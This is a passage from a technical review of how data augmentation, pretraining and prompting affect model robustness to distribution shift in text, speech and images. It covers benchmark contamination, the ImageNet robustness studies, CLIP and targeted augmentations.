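If the pretraining text includes other reviews from the same website, the model learns how people write there and keeps that knowledge when new reviews arrive. But if it includes the test reviews themselves, perhaps with their star ratings, the test score can be misleading. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test reviews right, and 300 of the 1,000 were in its pretraining text with their ratings. If it memorised all 300, it got only 600 of the other 700 right, so its accuracy on new reviews is about 86% instead of 90%.

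Both kinds of overlap bias the evidence towards finding augmentation redundant. Benchmarks consist mostly of public text, which pretraining is most likely to cover. Augmentation can help more with text that rarely appears in public, such as a company's repair notes or a dialect that people seldom write. Experiments on film reviews provide little evidence about those cases.

Recent evaluations haven't solved the problem. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) presents BOSS as a test of natural shift, but the BOSS data sets have been public since 2023 or earlier, so developers may have trained models on them. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, measures robustness to style with film-review sentences that software has altered, for example by changing "do" to "doth" or by paraphrasing the sentence. The altered wording is less likely to appear in pretraining text,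 but the shift is synthetic. The survey by Wang and colleagues notes that researchers had done little to find out whether robustness to synthetic shift carries over to natural shift in text.

### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

An engineer can also prompt a large language model with instructions and a few examples, without changing its weights. The model then has much less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of one labelled data set. Yuan and colleagues compared fine-tuned T5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo either with instructions alone or with instructions and examples from the training source.

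| Test data | Fine-tuned T5 | GPT-3.5, instructions | GPT-3.5, with examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon reviews (training source) | 90.9% | 85.6% | 87.8% |
| Short film reviews | 75.2% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Tweets | 49.9% | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| MNLI entailment (training source) | 89.4% | 68.8% | 68.1% |
| Contracts | 37.1% | 50.8% | 49.6% |
| WANLI | 63.3% | 49.0% | 49.5% |

T5 was better on the sources it had trained on, and GPT-3.5 was better on most of the others. WANLI is an exception, perhaps because GPT-3 generated it by imitating difficult patterns in MNLI, which T5 had trained on. Amazon examples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on Amazon reviews but lowered it on tweets. Examples taken from tweets also lowered accuracy on tweets, to 66.8%, so the change of domain does not seem to explain the drop.

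Fine-tuning does better on Calderon and colleagues' natural domains. The table compares the best fine-tuned model for each task with GPT-4 given four examples, using F1 scores averaged over three domains.

| Task | Fine-tuned, same domain | Fine-tuned, new domain | GPT-4, same domain | GPT-4, new domain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Entailment | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
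| Opinions of product features | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Question answering | 83.7 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 |

GPT-4 lost less in every task, but the fine-tuned models remained more accurate on entailment and question answering, even in a new domain. The two kinds of loss also measure different things, because only the four examples came from another domain for GPT-4. A small loss therefore shows that those examples had little influence, but not how GPT-4 would perform on a domain missing from its pretraining text.

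Both GPT models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. Larger models and broader pretraining may have closed many of these gaps, but late-2024 models still scored lower on Lin and colleagues' reasoning tests when the dialect changed.

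## How the evidence compares with image recognition

Researchers have tested hundreds of image classifiers on the same natural shifts, so they can fit a trend and see which models exceed it. Most studies of speech and text compare only a few models. The image results therefore show most clearly when augmentation produces effective robustness and when it only makes a model more accurate in general.

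### Synthetic shift and new photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions. The models sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Eighty-six used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as augmentation or adversarial training, and 30 were trained on far more data than ImageNet provides. The synthetic conditions included blur, pixel noise and simulated fog. The natural ones included video frames, objects photographed from unusual angles, and ImageNetV2, the replica of the ImageNet test set.

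Several techniques gave models substantial effective robustness to synthetic shift, but this hardly predicted their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial examples. Robustness to a few corruptions, such as blur and brightness changes, was a better predictor, but models trained on blurred or brightened images still had no substantial effective robustness on newly collected photographs.

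Adversarial training shows why a technique needs to do well on both of Taori's measures. One test took short stretches of video and counted a model as wrong if it misclassified any of the neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but a relative robustness of −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy than the trend predicted, but ordinary models still scored higher on the test.

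In image recognition, larger training sets were the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, but the gains were small and inconsistent. One model trained on an extra 300 million images lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the predicted 8.6. Another model trained on the same images did slightly worse than predicted.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Hendrycks also led the study of pretrained text classifiers. For the 2020 paper, the team collected 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories, including paintings, toys and embroideries. ImageNet's builders had asked for photographs only, so renditions are a real change for a model trained on it.

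The image recognition tests used two elaborate augmentations, AugMix and DeepAugment. AugMix combines simple operations at random, such as moving the image sideways or reducing the number of colours. DeepAugment passes each photograph through a network built for compressing or enlarging images, while randomly distorting the network's weights and internal values. The resulting image has odd textures, but the object usually remains recognisable. The table gives error rates.

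| Model | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| With random pixel noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| With AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| With AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| With pretraining on ten times as many labelled images | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8% | 58.7% |

With both augmentations, the error rate on photographs barely changed and the rate on renditions fell by 10.7 points. Taori and colleagues put the effective robustness of the same combination at 11.2 points, so the two teams agree about this case.

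Pretraining on ten times as many labelled images lowered the error rate on renditions by only 1.1 percentage points. However, pretraining on about a billion Instagram images lowered a larger network's error rate from 57.5% to 24.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram users post plenty of art, so that network may already have been trained on renditions.

Augmentation helped little when the subject of the picture changed. The same team trained classifiers to recognise types of business from photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. The error rate was 27.2% on other shopfronts from those countries and 56.7% on French ones. AugMix lowered the French error rate to 55.4%, and the three other augmentations raised it. The team also tested photographs of clothing, which varied in the garment's size, the viewpoint and how much of the garment was visible. Scores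 on unfamiliar images mostly rose only as much as scores on familiar ones.

The two teams most likely disagree because they emphasised different shifts. AugMix and DeepAugment disrupt textures and other fine detail, which also differ between a photograph and a painting. They don't reproduce the change to French architecture, or whatever subtle differences separate ImageNetV2 from the original test set.

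Hendrycks's team also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every technique that helped with synthetic corruptions helped with these too. They take this as support for synthetic tests in general, but it is better evidence that synthetic blur can stand in for real blur.

A newer study has the same limitation. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, pedestrian and so on. They compared the models' scores under 15 synthetic corruptions with their scores on real driving scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The overall correlation was 0.76, and they conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy.

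But these are raw scores, not corrected for each model's performance in clear weather. If every model lay exactly on one trend line for synthetic snow and another for real snow, the two scores would correlate almost perfectly, even though no model had any effective robustness. The results for single corruptions also suggest that general ability accounts for much of the correlation. Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.87), but synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than synthetic fog did (0.35).

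*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) concludes from 100,000 experiments that simple augmentations and pretraining both improve generalisation, while more complex models add little. The researchers created controlled shifts from image collections with several annotated attributes. Models performed worse on combinations of shifts than on single ones, and misleading correlations in the training data reduced performance more than unseen domains did. Neither of these 2025 studies overturns the finding that robustness to synthetic shifts often fails to carry over to new photographs.

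### The source of CLIP's robustness

OpenAI's CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and its first version trained on 400 million pairs from the web. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP loses about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered whether the smaller drop came from the size of the training set, its contents, the captions used in training, the written prompts used in testing, or the loss function.

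To test the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of models to match these photographs with their captions and another to predict the usual category labels. Both sets followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Changing CLIP's prompts altered its accuracy but gave no more robustness than mixing its answers with random guesses.

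They then trained a model on 15 million other Flickr pictures without showing it the captions. The first stage used SimCLR, which alters each picture in two ways and trains the network to match the two versions. In the second stage, they fine-tuned the network on 1.7 million of the pictures, labelling each with a category name found in its caption. This model had an accuracy of 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under natural shift. CLIP trained on the same 15 million pictures scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness.

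This experiment also bears on augmentation, because SimCLR depends on altered copies of images. The researchers found little or no effective robustness in a later version of SimCLR and similar methods pretrained on ImageNet. The choice of images therefore mattered much more than training on altered copies.

Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to the greater diversity of the web pictures. Their experiments show that the source of the pictures matters. Diversity is a plausible reason, but the Flickr collection also differs from ImageNet in other ways, such as how people chose the pictures. The evidence for Whisper is weaker, since no experiment on it has ruled out other explanations as systematically.

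### Augmentations aimed at a known shift

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, asked which properties of an example an augmentation should change. Some properties, such as the shape of an animal, indicate the label everywhere. Others vary from one source to another, and can be either accidental details or useful clues. In photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, the exact arrangement of trees behind the animal is accidental, but the type of habitat helps identify the animal, because an elephant is very unlikely in a Guatemalan forest.

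A *targeted augmentation* randomises the accidental details and keeps the useful clues. For the wildlife cameras, the team cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from another camera that had also photographed that species. A generic augmentation, such as flipping the picture, leaves the accidental details in place. Pasting the animal onto any background would remove accidental details such as the particular trees, but it would also remove the habitat, which is a useful clue.

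The same researchers applied this idea to sound. They trained classifiers to identify birds from mel spectrograms, using recordings from only nine microphones. The augmentation pasted each call into another recording from the same region and varied the sound level. This varied the effects of microphone hum and sensitivity but kept regional clues, such as insect sounds from the Amazon Basin.

The score on unfamiliar microphones rose to 37.8%, from 31.8% with the best of the other methods. The score on unfamiliar wildlife cameras rose from 33.3% to 36.5%. For detecting tumours in tissue from an unfamiliar hospital, randomly varying the stain colour raised the score from 75.3% to 90.5%. Gao's team reports effective robustness for the wildlife cameras. On the tumour images, ordinary models scatter too widely around the trend line for that measure to mean much, but a 15-point gain is still valuable.

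Their theory explains why more recordings from the same microphones wouldn't have solved the problem. In a linear model, the training data can't separate useful from accidental features if there are fewer sources than features that vary between sources. If microphones differ in five useful features and ten accidental ones, nine microphones are too few to separate the 15 features, however many hours each one records. If augmentation randomises the ten accidental features, only five remain, and nine microphones are enough. Adding microphones would also solve the problem, which may be one reason why new sources of speech often help more than extra hours.

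### Images, speech and text side by side

The table compares the three kinds of data on four questions.

| Question | Images | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does robustness to synthetic shift predict robustness to natural shift? | Hardly for new photographs, better for blur | Well for room acoustics, poorly for new speakers | Only if the invented errors resemble real ones |
| Does augmentation give effective robustness? | Yes on artwork, rarely on new photographs | Very probably on distant speech, with little sign of it on accents | Yes with counterfactual edits of reviews, rarely with random word edits |
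| Does broader data help more than augmentation? | Usually, but the gains vary widely | Usually, except against heavy noise | Yes in question answering, with few tests elsewhere |
| Does knowledge of the shift help? | Yes for stains and camera backgrounds | Yes for rooms and telephone bandwidth, only slightly for accents | Yes for misspelling and dialect |

Speech has an advantage in the first two rows because noise and echo follow known physical equations. Blur follows a similar equation, which may be why synthetic blur is a good guide to real blur. Accents are more like new scenes in photographs, since no equation turns a native speaker's vowels into a learner's, or an American shopfront into a French one.

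The text augmentations that helped most under natural shift relied on a person's knowledge of language, because text has no equivalent of faint noise. For example, crowd workers edited film reviews to change their verdicts.

Texts also contain more clues of the kind that Gao's team tries to preserve. For example, "unpredictable" is probably praise when it describes a plot but a complaint when it describes a car's brakes. An augmentation that removed every sign of what was being reviewed would make such reviews harder to classify. In speech recognition, the background noise rarely indicates which words someone is saying, so an engineer can randomise it freely.

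The fourth row needs a qualification, because knowledge of one shift may not help with another. Google's room simulator beat random masking only on the test set made with that simulator. Random phoneme edits worked almost as well as edits that imitated an Indian accent.

Miller and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why noise might leave more room for augmentation than other shifts do. Imagine two classes whose examples cluster around the points $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has the accuracy

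$$\text{acc}_{\text{in}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. Now let a shift multiply the distance between the classes by $\alpha$, multiply the spread by $\gamma$, and move the class centres in a random direction. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to $\theta$, so the movement hardly matters, and

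$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\gamma$ is 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 82% under the shift, and one with 98% falls to about 92%. Accuracy after the shift depends only on the classifier's in-distribution accuracy, so an augmentation can help only by raising that. Pretraining data could still lift a model above the line if it contained information about the direction of the shift.

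The argument fails if the original spread differs between directions and the shift adds equal noise in all of them. A classifier that relies on a direction with little natural variation then suffers most, and two classifiers with the same in-distribution accuracy can end up far apart. Training on noisy copies changes which directions a model relies on. In linear regression with squared error, averaging over added noise $\varepsilon$ of variance $s^2$ in each direction gives

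$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[(y-\theta\cdot(x+\varepsilon))^2\big]=(y-\theta\cdot x)^2+s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term penalises large weights. Miller and colleagues found that this penalty, known as ridge regularisation, gives effective robustness in their noisy version of the model.

A test of the theory used small photographs with added noise. When the noise was equal in every direction, in-distribution accuracy explained 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy photographs. The figure was 93% when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs.

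This may be why simulated rooms helped Ko's recogniser a lot on distant speech and only a little on telephone speech. But the theory covers simple classifiers, and the speech-command results don't fit it neatly. The trend in those results was clearer under added noise than on speech from other collections, perhaps partly because the tests on other collections used only a few of the commands.

The second row of the table rests on much less evidence for speech and text than for images. Taori's team compared 86 image models with robustness techniques to a trend fitted to 78 ordinary ones. The nearest equivalent in speech is the set of 40 small models that classify one-second commands. In text, Hendrycks and colleagues compared 13 models but did not test augmentation, and the larger studies mostly compare models and domains rather than augmentations. Their measures range from accuracy and F1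 to correlation with human ratings, and researchers seldom test competing methods on the same unfamiliar sources.

Even broad patterns may not transfer between images and text. Larger image networks usually lose less accuracy under shift, but the 2020 text study found no such benefit from larger versions of BERT. The argument that pretraining makes augmentation redundant comes mostly from text, and it does not hold for Hendrycks's image renditions, where augmentation helped far more than moderately broader pretraining did.

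### Accuracy on the wrong line

The relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can also reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which the image models that did best on familiar data did worst on unfamiliar data. They use "noisy data" in the paper's full title to mean wrong labels, not background sound.

Researchers in one study trained more than 400 models to name objects in satellite images. In the training data, geographic region was a misleading clue to the object, and each label had a 50% chance of being randomly corrupted. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. When the labels were correct, the two accuracies rose together, as they usually do. They also rose together, though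 less clearly, when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels.

Memorising a wrong label does damage because the useful features point to the correct answer, so the model has to put weight on irrelevant ones. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when a score is positive, and the useful features give an example a score of +1. Memorisation has also left a weight of 0.01 on each of 400 irrelevant features, whose contributions mostly cancel out on familiar data. If a shift moves each of these features by 0.5 in the harmful direction, the score falls by 2 and the answer becomes wrong. With only 100 such features, the score would fall by 0.5 and the answer would stay right.

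A larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise, even if the error rate stays the same. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, adding data with the same error rate raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. Their proof applies to linear classifiers and requires the shift to push mostly against the learned weights. A 50% label corruption rate is also extreme. The trend between the two accuracies can therefore reverse, but this result doesn't show that it often does.

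Text augmentation could create similar conditions. An engineer who makes several copies of each text, some with the wrong label, may fine-tune a large model until it has memorised them all. If she chooses the number of copies by accuracy on held-out text from the same source, she could pick a number that makes the model worse on text from other sources. The satellite results suggest that stopping training earlier would reduce this risk, and filtering out mislabelled copies should also help.

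Baranger and Maison set out to test Sanyal's claim on speech commands, but they added background sound to the clips and left the labels correct. The trend between accuracy on clean and noisy clips became tighter, with $R^2$ rising from 0.71 to above 0.87. This doesn't contradict Sanyal's result, because a clip of "yes" with an engine in the background is still correctly labelled. A direct test would give some of the training clips the wrong command, train the 40 classifiers until they had memorised the wrong labels, and compare their accuracy on held-out clips with their accuracy on Common Voice.
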